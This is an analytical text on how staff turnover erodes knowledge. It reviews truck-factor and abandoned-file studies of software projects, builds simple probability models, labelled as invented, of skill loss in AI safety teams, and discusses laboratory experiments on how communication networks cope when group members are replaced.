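A project's truck factor can depend heavily on which files the researchers include. Homebrew, a tool for installing software on Apple computers, had a truck factor of 250 when Avelino and colleagues included the thousands of installation recipes that volunteers had contributed. Without the recipes, it was two, because hardly anyone could maintain the program that used them.

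### What authorship leaves out

Reviewers often know code they didn't write. *Factoring Expertise, Workload, and Turnover into Code Review Recommendation* (2023) cites studies at Google and Microsoft in which reviewing doubled the number of files developers knew. If a company's developers review one another's code carefully, a truck factor based only on authorship will probably exaggerate the danger of losing some of them.

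The formula can also miss people whose departure would do serious harm. For *Invisible Labor*, Lange, Gibson and colleagues (2025) interviewed 19 open-source contributors. They point out that mentoring often happens in private chat groups, while GitHub's records track only code contributions. Someone who advises everyone, settles disputes or decides when a new version is ready may not be an author of any file, in which case the formula would give them no weight.

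Developers whom Avelino and colleagues surveyed also objected that the method treats every file as equally important and counts the loss of an author even if the file hasn't needed a change for years. It is also slow to reflect handovers. In six projects, a respondent said that the supposed main authors had already handed over to other people. Another developer argued that the real worry was "institutional memory getting lost", and that no program could measure this unless all of a project's communication was public.

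Code written by AI makes authorship harder to interpret, because a developer can save an AI-written file without learning much about it. *The Impact of Generative AI on Code Expertise Models* (2025) examines how such code affects estimates of expertise and of the truck factor.

### Projects that lost all their core developers

A truck factor is a prediction that a project will be in trouble if certain people leave. In *On the abandonment and survival of open source projects*, Avelino, Constantinou and colleagues (2019) examined what happened when such people left, using 1,932 of the most popular projects on GitHub. The truck factor was one for 57% of the projects and two for another 25%. In 315 projects (16%), all the core developers, meaning the people counted in the truck factor, had left.

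Of those 315 projects, 128 (41%) later gained at least one new core developer, and Avelino and colleagues counted these as survivors. Of the survivors, 64% gained one in the first year. In just over half of the surviving projects, all the new core developers had contributed before the old ones left. So contributors outside the core mattered, even though they counted for little in the truck factor.

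In 86% of the surviving projects, only one new core developer had stepped in, so the work often depended on a single person again.

In *Myth*, Nourry, Kondo and colleagues (2024) repeated the study with 36,464 projects, including many that were much less popular. The paper's full title calls it a myth that losing core developers is a critical issue for open-source communities, but the numbers look worse than the earlier ones.

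| | Avelino and colleagues | Nourry and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Projects studied | 1,932 | 36,464 |
| Lost all core developers at least once | 315 (16%) | 32,689 (90%) |
| Share of those that gained a new core developer | 41% | 27% |

Part of the gap between 16% and 90% comes from what counts as leaving. Avelino and colleagues treated developers as gone if their last commit came at least a year before anyone's most recent commit to the project. If all work stopped when the only core developer left, that developer's last commit was also the project's last, so the project didn't count as abandoned. Their method therefore missed projects that ended immediately, which makes losing a core team look rarer and recovery look more likely.

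Nourry and colleagues checked each project year by year and treated a developer as gone after a year without a commit, which can count a long break as a departure. When Avelino and colleagues tested their own one-year limit, they found that 18% of core developers had at some point stayed away for more than a year and then returned. Neither 16% nor 90% is a reliable estimate of how often a core team leaves for good.

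The title of the 2024 study is hard to defend. Its results show that projects commonly lose their core developers, but a common event can still do damage, and 73% of the affected projects never attracted a replacement. Many of these may have been small projects that had served their purpose, but Nourry and colleagues didn't test that, so their data don't show which projects were finished and which had failed.

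It is also hard to tell whether a departure caused a project's decline. Point Cloud Library, a project with more than 2,000 files, had a truck factor of six, and all six core developers had left by June 2015. A non-profit organisation had supported the project financially, but updates to its website and social media accounts stopped in 2014. Perhaps the loss of support drove the developers away and would have slowed the work even if they had stayed.

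Some projects coped well when core developers left. Homebrew-cask, an extension of Homebrew, lost its only core developer, but a remaining developer told Avelino and colleagues in the 2016 survey that the project was not in trouble. That developer credited thorough documentation and colleagues who were ready to teach newcomers the rules. Of the 33 developers who answered the 2019 survey after taking over an abandoned project, 17 said they did so because they used the software themselves. Five said they had struggled to get permission to change the project's main copy of the code.

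A company can pay a successor to do the job and give them access on the first day. One of the four core developers of IPython, a tool for interactive programming, said that if they all left, the project would hire more people. Avelino and colleagues acknowledge that departures may have very different effects in projects with financial support. The survival rate they report is therefore weak evidence of a company's chances of keeping a project going. A new hire still has to learn what their predecessor knew.

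The two studies of abandoned projects also treat everyone who stops committing as unavailable. Robillard's interviews with 27 developers and managers at three companies, reported in *Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Practice*, complicate that assumption. As *Balanced Knowledge Distribution among Software Development Teams* (2022) summarises the interviews, people who leave can sometimes still answer questions. But an expert who is only away for a while can be missed just as badly if an urgent problem comes up.

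### Files that nobody left understands

Most departures involve only part of a team. Rigby, Zhu and colleagues (2016), in *Quantifying and Mitigating Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss*, measured the effects of such departures in Google's Chrome browser and in a project at Avaya, a telecommunications company. They assumed that only the last person to change a line of code understands it. They called a file abandoned when people who had left the project were the last to change at least 90% of its lines. A file no longer counted as abandoned if someone still on the project changed enough of it.

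At Avaya, an average of 209 files became abandoned every three months. Half of the quarters had losses of 130 files or fewer, but the worst 5% averaged 797, nearly four times the overall average. Losses at Chrome were similarly uneven. A manager who planned for average losses would be badly unprepared when several important people left at about the same time.

The exact size of the worst losses is uncertain because Rigby and colleagues had only eight quarters of data for Avaya and 17 for Chrome. Five per cent of eight quarters is less than half a quarter, so the figure of 797 must come from a curve fitted to the data. In *Revisiting Turnover-Induced Knowledge Loss in Software Projects*, Nassif and Robillard repeated the analysis on eight open-source projects, including Chromium, on which Chrome is built. They found that bad quarters could be even further from the average. The table shows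 five of the eight projects.

| Project | Approximate number of files | Quarters of data | Average files abandoned per quarter | Average in the worst 5% of quarters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIMP (image editor) | 3,200 | 68 | 6 | 65 |
| Kodi (media player) | 4,000 | 18 | 134 | 1,069 |
| Linux | 35,000 | 27 | 297 | 1,218 |
| Chromium | 30,000 | 22 | 268 | 700 |
| Gitlab CE (code hosting) | 1,500 | 9 | 9 | 17 |

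The estimated loss in Kodi's worst quarters equals about 25% of all its files. For Chromium it is only about 2%, even though the project is far larger. In GIMP, at least half of the quarters had no losses, so people could have learned little about the danger from a long calm period.

Rigby and colleagues also simulated the same number of developers leaving each quarter, but chose them at random. The simulated losses were generally larger than the real ones. Nassif and Robillard found the same in seven of their eight projects, all except Linux. This is probably because people who have contributed a lot are less likely to leave. If so, a truck factor exaggerates the usual risk, because it is calculated as if the most knowledgeable people leave first. It is still useful for thinking about unusual events, such as a dispute that makes the most committed people leave together.

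When a file lost its owners, experienced colleagues usually took it over. *Quantifying and mitigating turnover-induced knowledge loss*, Wilson's (2021) review of the study by Rigby and colleagues, reports that 81% of the developers who adopted such files at Avaya had been there for at least a year. The figure for Chrome was 54%, and newcomers in their first three months adopted only 16% of the files. New staff therefore don't directly replace the people who left. The remaining experts take on more, and the project may come to depend on them even more heavily.

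In seven of the eight projects that Nassif and Robillard studied, at least a quarter of the abandoned files were still abandoned two years later. In five, more than half were. This may be harmless if the files work and nobody needs to change them, but the data also fit the possibility that people avoid them because no one is confident of changing them safely.

A file's recovery is just as ambiguous. It counts as recovered once current developers have rewritten enough of its lines, even if they did so carelessly or without understanding why the original author had written them that way.

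### Whether the work got worse

A project can have a serious weakness for years even if nobody leaves. Avelino and colleagues note that until 2014 a single developer maintained OpenSSL, a library of encryption code that two-thirds of all web servers used. That year, people discovered Heartbleed, a flaw in OpenSSL that affected millions of websites. The 2019 study would have classed a project like this as active because its core developer was still making changes.

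Foucault and colleagues, cited by Nassif and Robillard, found that software quality was lower where people had joined or left a project, but they found no significant link between quality and moves within the project. This would make sense if people who change roles can still help their old colleagues, but there are other possible reasons. For example, a project in trouble may produce more bugs and also drive people away.

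Another study, by Ferreira and colleagues, covered 174 open-source projects. According to a summary by Nourry and colleagues, projects with higher turnover tended to fix bugs more slowly. Slow repairs can matter for safety, but repair speed is a poor measure of judgement. A team that releases a product on weak evidence may see no problems for a long time, and bug reports won't show that an experienced colleague would have objected.

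Interviews at a national space research centre covered knowledge closer to the kind that safety work needs. For *Learning From Software Failures* (2025), researchers asked ten staff how they learned from software failures. Six said that people joined and left so often that teams lost knowledge of past failures. Senior colleagues passed on lessons one to one, but one participant said that somebody joined and somebody left every six months. Another said that senior engineers were too busy to write down what they knew, and that people struggled to find usable lessons even in existing documents.

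In the seven-person example, Goran left with lessons like these. The interviews record what staff believed their teams had lost, but they don't show how often a team later repeated a failure that a former colleague could have warned it about.

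## What simple models predict when people leave

Project records can show whether everyone who understood a file has left. No AI lab has published such a record for its safety know-how, but simple arithmetic shows how much it protects a lab when a second or third person learns a skill, and under what conditions that protection fails.

### How much a second holder helps

Suppose each person in a lab has a chance p of leaving in a given year, independently of the others. The lab loses a skill only if everyone who holds it leaves, so the chance of losing a skill with k holders is pᵏ. If p is 20%, the chance is 20% with one holder, 4% with two and 0.8% with three.

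Now imagine a lab that depends on 40 skills. Every number about this lab is invented, including the 20%.

| Holders of each skill (invented) | Number of skills (invented) | Chance of losing each skill in a year | Expected losses in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 20 | 20% | 4.00 |
| Two | 12 | 4% | 0.48 |
| Three | 8 | 0.8% | 0.06 |
| All skills | 40 | | 4.54 |

The invented lab loses about 4.5 skills a year, and nearly nine-tenths of that loss comes from skills that only one person holds. If ten of those skills each gain a second holder, the expected loss among the ten falls from 2 to 0.4 a year, and the total falls to about 2.9.

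Teaching a second person a skill that only one person holds reduces the expected loss by 0.16 skills a year. Teaching a third person a skill that two people hold reduces it by only 0.032, a fifth as much. A lab with little time for teaching should start with the skills that only one person holds, unless a skill held by two people is so important that even a 4% annual chance of losing it is too high.

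Teaching the ten skills would cut the invented lab's yearly skill loss by at least about a third at the turnover rates of two real workforces, though neither resembles an AI lab. *Turnover Contagion* (Felps, Mitchell and colleagues, 2009) reported voluntary turnover of 12.9% a year at a regional American bank. At 13%, teaching would reduce the lab's loss from 2.8 skills a year to 1.7. *Network Contagion in Financial Labor Markets* (AlKetbi, Yam and colleagues, 2025) followed 121,883 licensed finance professionals in Hong Kong, of whom 2.3% left their firm in an average month, or about 24% in a year. At 24%, the loss would fall from 5.6 skills a year to 3.8.

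Backup also weakens over time if the lab doesn't replace people who leave. Each holder has a 49% chance of leaving within three years, so a lab that starts with two holders of a skill and never replaces them has a 24% chance of losing it. Training a replacement at the end of every year in which one of the two had left would reduce that chance to about 12%. Starting with three holders and never replacing them gives about the same chance of loss.

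The calculations also assume that the second person learns the skill as well as the first person knows it. If half the lessons fail, teaching ten skills saves 0.8 skills a year instead of 1.6. Lessons are more likely to fail for judgement built up over years of working together than for something an expert forgot to mention.

### One hub or twenty specialists

The twenty single-holder skills could belong to twenty different people, or one hub could hold them all. The expected loss is four skills a year in both cases, but in the second case a single departure would lose all twenty at once.

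| In one year, with invented numbers | Twenty people with one skill each | One hub with all twenty skills |
|---|---|---|
| Expected losses | 4 | 4 |
| Chance of losing nothing | 1.2% | 80% |
| Chance of losing ten or more | 0.3% | 20% |
| Chance of losing all twenty | 1 in 95 trillion | 20% |

A manager who looked only at the average would see no difference. With the hub, most years pass without any loss, which can make the arrangement seem safer than it is. Real losses can be lopsided too. At Avaya, the average loss was 209 files a quarter, but Rigby and colleagues report that losses would exceed 642 files in one quarter out of twenty.

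Whether the hub is the greater danger depends on how the harm grows as the lab loses skills. The hub is more dangerous if the lab can cope with losing four skills but not twenty. But a lab that needs all twenty to release a model safely is better off with a hub. It keeps the full set in 80% of years, compared with about 1% with twenty specialists, because it has to retain only one person instead of twenty.

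So the warning about hubs holds only if losing many skills at once is much worse than losing the same number one at a time. This is plausible for safety work. If one tester leaves, colleagues who know related tests can help a newcomer work out what the tester knew, but the newcomer has nobody to ask if the person who left was the only one who understood any of the tests.

The same trade-off affects how a lab should back up its hub. It could have one deputy learn all twenty skills, or have twenty colleagues learn one each. Either plan cuts the expected loss from 4 skills to 0.8. With a single deputy, the lab has a 4% chance of losing all twenty skills and otherwise loses none. With twenty colleagues, a total loss is almost impossible, but the chance of losing at least one skill is about 20%, because if the hub leaves, at least one of the twenty will probably leave too in the same year.

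### When the holders leave together

Multiplying the chances works only if people leave independently. Suppose there is also a chance q, here an invented 5%, that all the holders of a skill leave together in a given year. In the other 95% of years they leave independently, as before. The chance of losing the skill becomes

q + (1 − q)pᵏ

| Holders | Chance of loss if departures are independent | Chance of loss with a 5% chance of a joint departure |
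|---|---|---|
| One | 20% | 24% |
| Two | 4% | 8.8% |
| Three | 0.8% | 5.8% |
| Ten | 0.00001% | 5.0% |

The chance of losing the skill never falls below 5%, however many people learn it. The comparison exaggerates the effect a little, because adding joint departures also raises each person's chance of leaving from 20% to 24%. Lowering p to keep each person's total chance at 20% still leaves a 7.4% chance of losing the skill with two holders and 5.4% with three.

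A third holder still lowers the chance of loss by 3.0 percentage points, nearly as much as the 3.2 before. But more teaching inside the same group can't remove the risk that remains.

Choosing people who are unlikely to leave for the same reason can reduce the chance of losing the skill. Suppose the two holders work in different teams, and each team has an independent 5% chance of leaving as a group. Each holder then has a 24% chance of leaving, and the chance that both leave is 0.24 × 0.24, or 5.8%. Two people in separate teams protect the skill just as well as three people in one team. But this works only if whatever makes a team leave affects that team alone. A dispute about the company's direction could affect both teams.

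### Why departures might cluster

A 1986 study by the organisational researchers Krackhardt and Porter found that employees who quit were more likely than those who stayed to be "structurally equivalent" to one another, according to Monge and Contractor's review, *Emergence of Communication Networks*. Strictly, two people are structurally equivalent if they have links to exactly the same others. In the seven-person group, Ben and Dev come close, since both talk with Ana and Chloe but don't talk regularly with each other.

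Absence from work was more closely related to friendship than quitting was. Krackhardt and Porter suggested that people take their cue about skipping work from friends, but that quitting has more to do with a person's role, so that others in similar roles influence it more. Feeley and Barnett's study of a supermarket, which Monge and Contractor also describe, found that both similar positions and social influence predicted who would leave.

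If people in similar roles also tend to leave AI labs together, the case for redundancy is weaker, because they are the most likely to have the same skills. A manager who counts two testers as each other's backup may have picked the two people most likely to resign in the same year. This is an inference from other workplaces, and nobody has tested it in an AI lab.

Felps and colleagues propose that people compare themselves with their coworkers, and that seeing others look for jobs makes leaving seem more realistic. They surveyed 8,663 employees of an American hospitality company and recorded who quit over the next 18 months. People were more likely to quit if their coworkers had weak ties to the job and the area, even after the researchers accounted for each person's own ties, job satisfaction and commitment. At a bank, they also asked whether people had revised a résumé or gone to an interview,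 and found that coworkers' job hunting helped predict who would quit. Because they measured these things before anyone left, their evidence is stronger than a count of departures that happened close together.

In the Hong Kong study, people were 23% more likely than usual to leave when more than 30% of their peers had left within six months. Suppose that one holder's departure from the invented lab had the same effect on the other holder. The second person's chance of leaving would rise from 20% to 24.6%, and the chance of losing a two-holder skill would rise from 4% to about 5%. Adding a 5% chance of a joint departure instead would raise it to 8.8%. So if these figures are any guide, a lab should worry more about a single event that drives a whole group out than about resignations spreading slowly among colleagues.

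AlKetbi and colleagues can't say how much of the 23% is due to influence, because they counted people as peers if they worked for the same firm at the same time, whether or not they ever spoke. A firm closing a department would produce the same pattern even if no one's departure influenced anyone else's. The cause doesn't affect coverage, since the lab loses the knowledge either way. But it matters to a manager trying to prevent the next departure, because persuading one influential person to stay won't help if everyone is reacting to the same decision.

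Networks can also change because people are about to leave. Researchers writing on a London School of Economics blog found that people who were thinking of quitting already had very different networks from those who weren't. Researchers who map contacts just before a departure may therefore mistake an effect of the decision to quit for its cause.

Departures can even make others more likely to stay. *Exit Ripple Effects* (Gamba, Yu and colleagues, 2024) cites a 1985 study by Krackhardt and Porter, which found that people who remained could become more committed and more satisfied. But *Network Perceptions and Turnover in Three Organizations* (2010), a book chapter on fast food restaurants, cites a case study of an organisation in crisis in which turnover had potentially devastating effects on the attitudes of those who stayed. The reason for leaving may explain the difference. A colleague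 who leaves for a better job may affect the others less than one who leaves because the company has broken a promise.

Sometimes several safety researchers have left an AI lab at about the same time, so the chance of a joint departure is not zero. Those events alone don't show how likely the people who share a particular skill are to leave together.

### What losing hubs does to communication

The coverage model ignores who talks to whom. *Error and attack tolerance of complex networks* (Albert, Jeong and Barabási, 2000) contains the best-known model of what happens to such links. It compares two kinds of computer-generated network, each with 10,000 points and 20,000 links. In an exponential network, every point has roughly the same number of links, while in a scale-free network most points have very few and a handful of hubs have a great many.

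Albert and colleagues then removed points, either at random or starting with the most connected, and measured the average number of steps between those that remained. In the scale-free network, removing 5% of the points at random didn't change this distance. Removing the most connected 5% doubled it, and the network broke into many small pieces once they had removed about 18% of the points in this order. The exponential network broke up at about 28%, and it hardly mattered which points they removed.

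Hubs are rare, so a random removal usually hits a point with few links and few routes through it. The internet was even more vulnerable to losing its hubs. In a map of 6,209 of its parts, removing the best-connected 2.5% more than tripled the average distance between parts, while removing the same share at random had no effect.

A lab with strong hubs might therefore communicate well through years of ordinary turnover, then be badly disrupted when a few particular people leave. Ordinary turnover may do even less damage than random removal, since heavy contributors to software projects seem less likely to leave. Losing the best-known researchers to a rival is closer to a targeted attack.

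But this result concerns connectivity, not coverage. The points in the model differ only in their links, and none holds unique knowledge, so the model wouldn't capture the loss of someone like Goran. Applying it to small groups also requires caution, since 5% of a twenty-person team is one person. The model also doesn't let the remaining points form new links, as people would after a colleague leaves.

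Gamba and colleagues studied a year of instant messages among about 120,000 employees of one company. They inferred about 40,000 departures from when people stopped using the messaging system. For each departure, they followed the people who had been in touch with the leaver six to ten weeks before it, and compared them with similar groups around someone who had stayed.

After someone left, their former contacts became less connected to one another. Their closeness fell by 0.42 standard deviations relative to the comparison groups and kept falling in the following weeks. Each person's contact with the rest of the company recovered fairly quickly, but the old group did not re-form. More of the former contacts also left or fell silent than in the comparison groups, which is further evidence that departures cluster.

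The company was unusual because new regulations had banned part of its business, and the damage within groups was roughly three to four times greater after the ban took effect. Gamba and colleagues also couldn't tell resignations from dismissals. If the company closed a whole unit, its members would lose touch and leave for the same reason, and the first departure would not have caused the rest.

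A study of 38 restaurants in one chain, *Turnover, social capital losses, and performance*, found that restaurants performed worse when departures broke up their communication networks. The link was clearer where overall turnover was low. *Attention CEOs*, the University of Arkansas' plain-language account of the research, explains that losing the first few highly central people does disproportionate harm to an otherwise stable workforce. A lab that rarely loses anyone may therefore be poorly prepared to lose a hub.

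The restaurant researchers also expected the network's density to affect the damage, but the data didn't support this. This is weak evidence against Licorish and MacDonell's proposal to rely on highly connected networks for protection, although running a restaurant takes very different know-how from the kind they studied.

### Teams, hierarchies and newcomers who learn

In the coverage model, a skill is either present or gone. Carley (1992), in *Organizational Learning and Personnel Turnover*, instead simulated an organisation whose members build up knowledge through experience. The organisation faces a continuous series of similar but not identical problems, each too complex for one person to have all the necessary information or skill. Members base decisions on their own past experience, and when they leave, the organisation loses some of that experience.

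Carley found that teams generally learned faster and better than hierarchies, but high turnover affected hierarchies less, especially if the task couldn't be divided into separate parts. Deciding whether a model is safe to release seems to be such a task, because a doubt about one test can change how another should be interpreted.

According to Carley, the effects of turnover depend on an organisation's memory, which consists partly of what individuals remember and partly of who advises whom. The hierarchies' advantage may arise because a manager who has learned how far to trust a testing group still knows this after one tester leaves. If so, the advantage depends on the manager staying.

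The result also concerns only how much turnover changes performance, so a team might lose more than a hierarchy when people leave and still make better decisions. Carley's simulation is a poor guide for a lab whose staff deliberately teach one another, because its simulated members learn only from their own experience.

### What nobody has measured in an AI lab

To replace the invented numbers with real ones, a lab would first need to list the skills its safety work depends on and the people who could use each skill without help. No lab has published such a list. Outsiders have estimated retention rates at some labs, but a company-wide rate can differ greatly from the rate among the few people who can run a particular test.

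Nobody has published measurements of how well a second person learns these skills, how long a lab takes to rediscover a skill it has lost, or how much worse its safety decisions become in the meantime. Without measurements of the effect on safety decisions, researchers can't use a count of lost skills to estimate the danger.

A lab could find out much of this by asking its staff and having them try one another's work. The chance of a joint departure would be much harder to estimate, because such events are rare. If the true chance were 5% a year, a lab would have a 60% chance of going ten years without one, so a decade without a joint departure would be weak evidence that the risk is low.

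## Laboratory experiments on turnover in communication networks

Project records rarely show whether a departure caused a team's later struggles. In a laboratory, researchers decide who leaves, who takes over and who may talk to whom, so they can separate the effects of a departure from those of its usual causes. Their results complicate the warning about hubs, because in the most relevant experiment, groups that communicated through a hub did better after a newcomer replaced one member than when nobody left.

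### Circles and wheels

The method goes back to a doctoral thesis at MIT, *Some Effects of Certain Communication Patterns Upon Group Performance* (Leavitt, 1949), which became a well-known article in 1951. Leavitt sat five students around a table divided by partitions and gave each a card with five symbols. Only one symbol appeared on all five cards, and everyone had to find out which. The students could communicate only by pushing notes through slots, and Leavitt closed some slots to create four communication patterns.

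In the circle, each person could write to two neighbours. The chain was a circle with one link missing. In the wheel, four people could write only to a fifth person in the middle. The Y fell between the chain and the wheel. Five groups worked in each pattern, and each solved 15 problems. The table gives averages per group, except for enjoyment, which is an average of individual ratings.

| Pattern | Fastest correct solution (seconds) | Fewest notes for a correct solution | Wrong answers | Wrong answers never corrected | Enjoyment of own job (0 to 100) |
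|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Circle | 50.4 | 19.6 | 16.6 | 6.4 | 66 |
| Chain | 53.2 | 11.2 | 9.8 | 6.2 | 62 |
| Y | 35.4 | 9.8 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 58 |
| Wheel | 32.0 | 8.0 | 9.8 | 2.2 | 47 |

The wheel groups soon settled on sending everything to the person in the middle, and all five groups solved at least one problem with eight notes, the fewest possible for five people. The circle groups never settled on a system. Solution times varied so much that Leavitt didn't rank the patterns on overall speed, but the wheel groups' best times were clearly faster than the circle groups'.

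One group inflated the wheel's error count, probably making 34 of its 49 wrong answers, because the person in the middle mistook colleagues' symbols for finished answers and passed them on. Leavitt suspected that people at the edge of a network tend to accept whatever the person at the centre sends them, while people in a circle check it. Circle groups corrected 61% of their wrong answers, compared with 37% in the chain and 38% in the Y.

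A centre can also keep bad ideas from spreading. *The benefits of network centralization for collective intelligence* reports an experiment with 1,620 people and argues that a central group can stop people at the edges from influencing one another too much while they are still searching for a solution.

Leavitt didn't study groups that lost members. He also didn't test a group in which everyone could write to everyone else, though he expected it to behave much like the circle.

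### Replacing one person in four

For *The Effects of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory*, Argote, Aven and Kush (2018) recruited 109 groups of four people through a university and asked each group to build a small program that sorted news items by date, removed duplicates and let a user search by keyword. Members worked on a shared screen from separate rooms, using software that almost none of them knew. Each member received written information about a different part of the software, but nobody told them that their information differed.

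In the fully connected groups, everyone could send instant messages to everyone else. In the hub-and-spoke groups, three members could write only to the fourth. After 30 minutes of practice, a newcomer replaced one randomly chosen member in 67 of the groups. The newcomer took over the leaver's position in the network and received the same training and specialised information. The group then had 30 minutes to write the program and, in most cases, five minutes to suggest improvements to it.

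Argote and colleagues measured performance by counting the errors in the program and the suggestions that were new and feasible. They measured transactive memory (knowing who knows what) with a 15-item questionnaire. They gave the questionnaire averages as numbers but showed most of the other averages only in graphs, so the first two rows of the table are estimates calculated from their regression results.

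| Average per group | Fully connected, nobody left | Fully connected, one newcomer | Hub-and-spoke, nobody left | Hub-and-spoke, one newcomer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the program | 2.1 | 2.9 | 2.8 | 1.2 |
| New features suggested | 5.2 | 3.9 | 3.4 | 4.8 |
| Transactive memory score | 55.1 | 52.4 | 50.9 | 52.9 |

The fully connected groups did worse on all three measures when they had a newcomer, and the hub-and-spoke groups did better. The hub-and-spoke groups with a newcomer made fewer errors than any other groups, including fully connected groups that had stayed together.

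The evidence is strongest for a difference in how replacing a member affected the two networks. Replacement reduced errors by an estimated 1.6 in hub-and-spoke groups and increased them by an estimated 0.7 in fully connected groups, a difference of 2.3 (p < 0.05). The effect on the number of new features also favoured hub-and-spoke groups, by 2.6 (p < 0.05). The benefit to hub-and-spoke groups is more certain than the harm to fully connected groups. The fall in errors is more than twice its standard error, while the rise is smaller than its standard error of 0.86 and could easily be due to chance.

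After a replacement, the gap between the two networks was also about 1.6 errors, or 0.6 of a standard deviation, which researchers usually call a medium-sized effect. But the network and the replacement together explained only 6% of the variation in errors, because groups differed a great deal for other reasons.

### How a hub may help a newcomer

Argote and colleagues think the difference comes from how easily a newcomer can see what to do. A newcomer to a hub-and-spoke group can easily see that everyone sends what they know to the hub. A fully connected group works out its own arrangement to suit its members, and a newcomer can't readily see what it is.

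The messages fit this explanation. In one fully connected group, a member told another that the newcomer was doing something random, and neither seems to have asked the newcomer about it. In a hub-and-spoke group where the newcomer had just become the hub, another member explained that the newcomer's job was to carry messages between the others.

Hub-and-spoke groups also exchanged more messages per available channel than fully connected groups, especially when they had a newcomer. Argote and colleagues estimate that this extra communication made their transactive memory 0.22 standard deviations stronger than that of fully connected groups when nobody left, and 0.57 stronger after a replacement. Part of the difference in messages per channel arises because a hub-and-spoke group has three channels and a fully connected group has six, so the same number of messages gives the hub-and-spoke group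 twice the score. Hub-and-spoke groups also sent newcomers a larger share of their messages, but when the newcomer was the hub, the others had nobody else to write to.

Transactive memory also explains less of the result than the paper's title suggests. Among groups with a newcomer, the extra communication in hub-and-spoke groups was associated with stronger transactive memory, which accounts for about 0.5 fewer errors. But those groups also had weaker transactive memory for reasons unrelated to the amount of communication, which accounts for about 0.4 more errors. The net effect is less than 0.1 errors out of a gap of 1.6. Most of the advantage must have come from something else, perhaps from newcomers starting work readily when their job was obvious.

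When nobody left, weaker transactive memory could fully explain the hub-and-spoke groups' extra errors. This explanation is less certain than the effect of the network itself, because Argote and colleagues assigned networks at random but could only measure transactive memory. Members filled in the questionnaire after both tasks, so those who had just seen their program work may have rated their teamwork more highly.

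### Whether it mattered that the hub left

Hub-and-spoke groups had almost the same results whether they lost the hub or one of the other three members. Groups with a new hub made 1.22 errors on average, suggested 4.5 new features and scored 52.2 for transactive memory, compared with 1.23, 5.0 and 53.6 for groups whose newcomer took another position. The differences in new features and transactive memory weren't statistically significant, and neither was the difference in the amount of communication with the newcomer.

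This is weak evidence that hubs are as easy to replace as anyone else. The difference in errors had a standard error of 0.81, so the data are compatible with a new hub causing as many as 1.6 extra errors per group. That is as large as the hub-and-spoke groups' advantage over fully connected groups with a newcomer.

The experiment also left out most of what makes real hubs hard to replace. Argote and colleagues chose the hubs at random, and a hub held no more specialised information than anyone else. In the IBM teams, by contrast, the busiest commenters also resolved most of the tasks. Argote and colleagues acknowledge that losing a central member might matter more when central members also have more experience or skill, as they often do.

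In the experiment, the messaging software gave a new hub all the old hub's contacts at once, whereas Emil's successor in the seven-person example would have to build new ones. Every newcomer also received the leaver's specialised information, so connectivity and coverage were both complete again before the group started work. The group lost only half an hour of practice with one person.

### When people keep working around someone who has gone

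Lewis, Belliveau and colleagues (2007), in *Group cognition, membership change, and performance*, studied groups that kept some members and replaced others. They found that the remaining members kept using the division of knowledge they had developed in the original group, which made them less efficient.

*The Influence of Communication Networks and Turnover on Transactive Memory Systems* (Kush, 2016), a doctoral thesis that contains an earlier version of the 109-group study, describes a comparison in which groups that had lost one member did worse than groups that had stayed together. More surprisingly, they also did worse than groups in which nobody had worked together before. Lewis and colleagues suggested that the remaining members assumed the newcomer would take over the leaver's part. Strangers can't make that assumption, so they have to find out what each of them can do.

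In a safety team, this kind of mistake could leave a gap that nobody notices. In the seven-person group, only Ana and Chloe can recognise a misleading test result. Suppose Chloe leaves and the newcomer is better at training models than at judging tests. If the others rely on the newcomer to catch misleading results as Chloe did, they will think two people are doing that job when only Ana is.

Lewis and colleagues also found that groups avoided the inefficiencies when, before starting the task, their longer-serving members reflected on what the group collectively knew. A lab could try this remedy in an afternoon, but it can only help people find and use knowledge that somebody still has, so it would not recover what only Goran remembered.

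Fully connected groups in the 2018 experiment did worse with a newcomer, more likely because they neglected the newcomer than because of the problem that Lewis and colleagues found. The newcomer had the same specialised information as the person who left, so the old division of knowledge still fitted.

### Whether knowing who knows what protects a group

Kush had 68 groups of three people build electrical circuits. He used training to give some groups stronger transactive memory than others, and replaced a member in some of the groups. Groups with strong transactive memory were less affected by turnover, while those with weak transactive memory did worse unless their members changed roles. Kush had expected turnover to hurt groups with strong transactive memory the most, because their members depend more on one another.

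This is hard to reconcile with the 2007 experiment, in which an established division of knowledge hindered groups. Perhaps knowing one another's skills helps people adjust to a departure only if they reconsider who should do what. Lewis and colleagues prompted their groups to do this, and Kush's groups with weaker transactive memory benefited from a similar step, changing roles. But changing roles didn't help the groups with strong transactive memory, so the two results don't support a single rule.

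Who leaves may matter as well. *Exploring the Benefits and Boundaries of Transactive Memory Systems* (2014) argues that transactive memory, a team's shared sense of who knows what, helps the team withstand the loss of a member, but helps less when that member is critical. Transactive memory might therefore give a lab less protection against losing a hub, because the person the remaining staff would know to ask may be the one who left.

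Kush describes a 1996 study by Moreland, Argote and Krishnan which showed that people lose the benefits of transactive memory when they switch groups. If the same is true of AI labs, then when a researcher moves to a rival, the first lab loses both the researcher's skill at testing models and their ease of working with colleagues whose strengths they know, but the rival gains only the skill.

### From half an hour to several years

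Random assignment is the great strength of these experiments. It means that hub-and-spoke groups in the 2018 study can't have done better just because more capable people chose to work that way, an explanation that studies of real projects can seldom rule out. The result also agrees with Carley's simulation, in which high turnover affected hierarchies less than teams.

The knowledge in the 2018 experiment was easy to replace. People learned what they needed from written materials and a short video, then practised for half an hour. No lab can fully write down what an evaluator has learned over years about which test results to distrust. The experiment therefore tests how a group coordinates when a member is replaced by someone equally well informed. The closest counterpart in an AI lab would be replacing an experienced tester with one from a rival company, and even then the newcomer would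 not know the lab's own history.

The groups were also very new, which may have made replacement look better than it would in an established team. Hirst, in *Effects of membership change on open discussion and team performance*, surveyed 41 research and development teams over time. More membership change went with more open discussion and better performance in newly formed teams, but with less open discussion and worse performance in long-serving ones. Hirst didn't decide who left, so a decline in an old team could have caused the departures. Still, the pattern gives reason to doubt that a safety team that is several years old would gain from replacing a member as the hub-and-spoke groups did.

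The effect of membership change also depends on the kind of task. In *Membership Matters*, Arrow and McGrath (1993) followed 22 groups of three to five people, some of which had a temporary guest or an absent member. These groups did better on a task that called for reflection, but the changes had no effect on other tasks. Safety work includes both routine testing and judgements about whether the evidence is good enough, so a newcomer might improve the judgements without affecting the testing.

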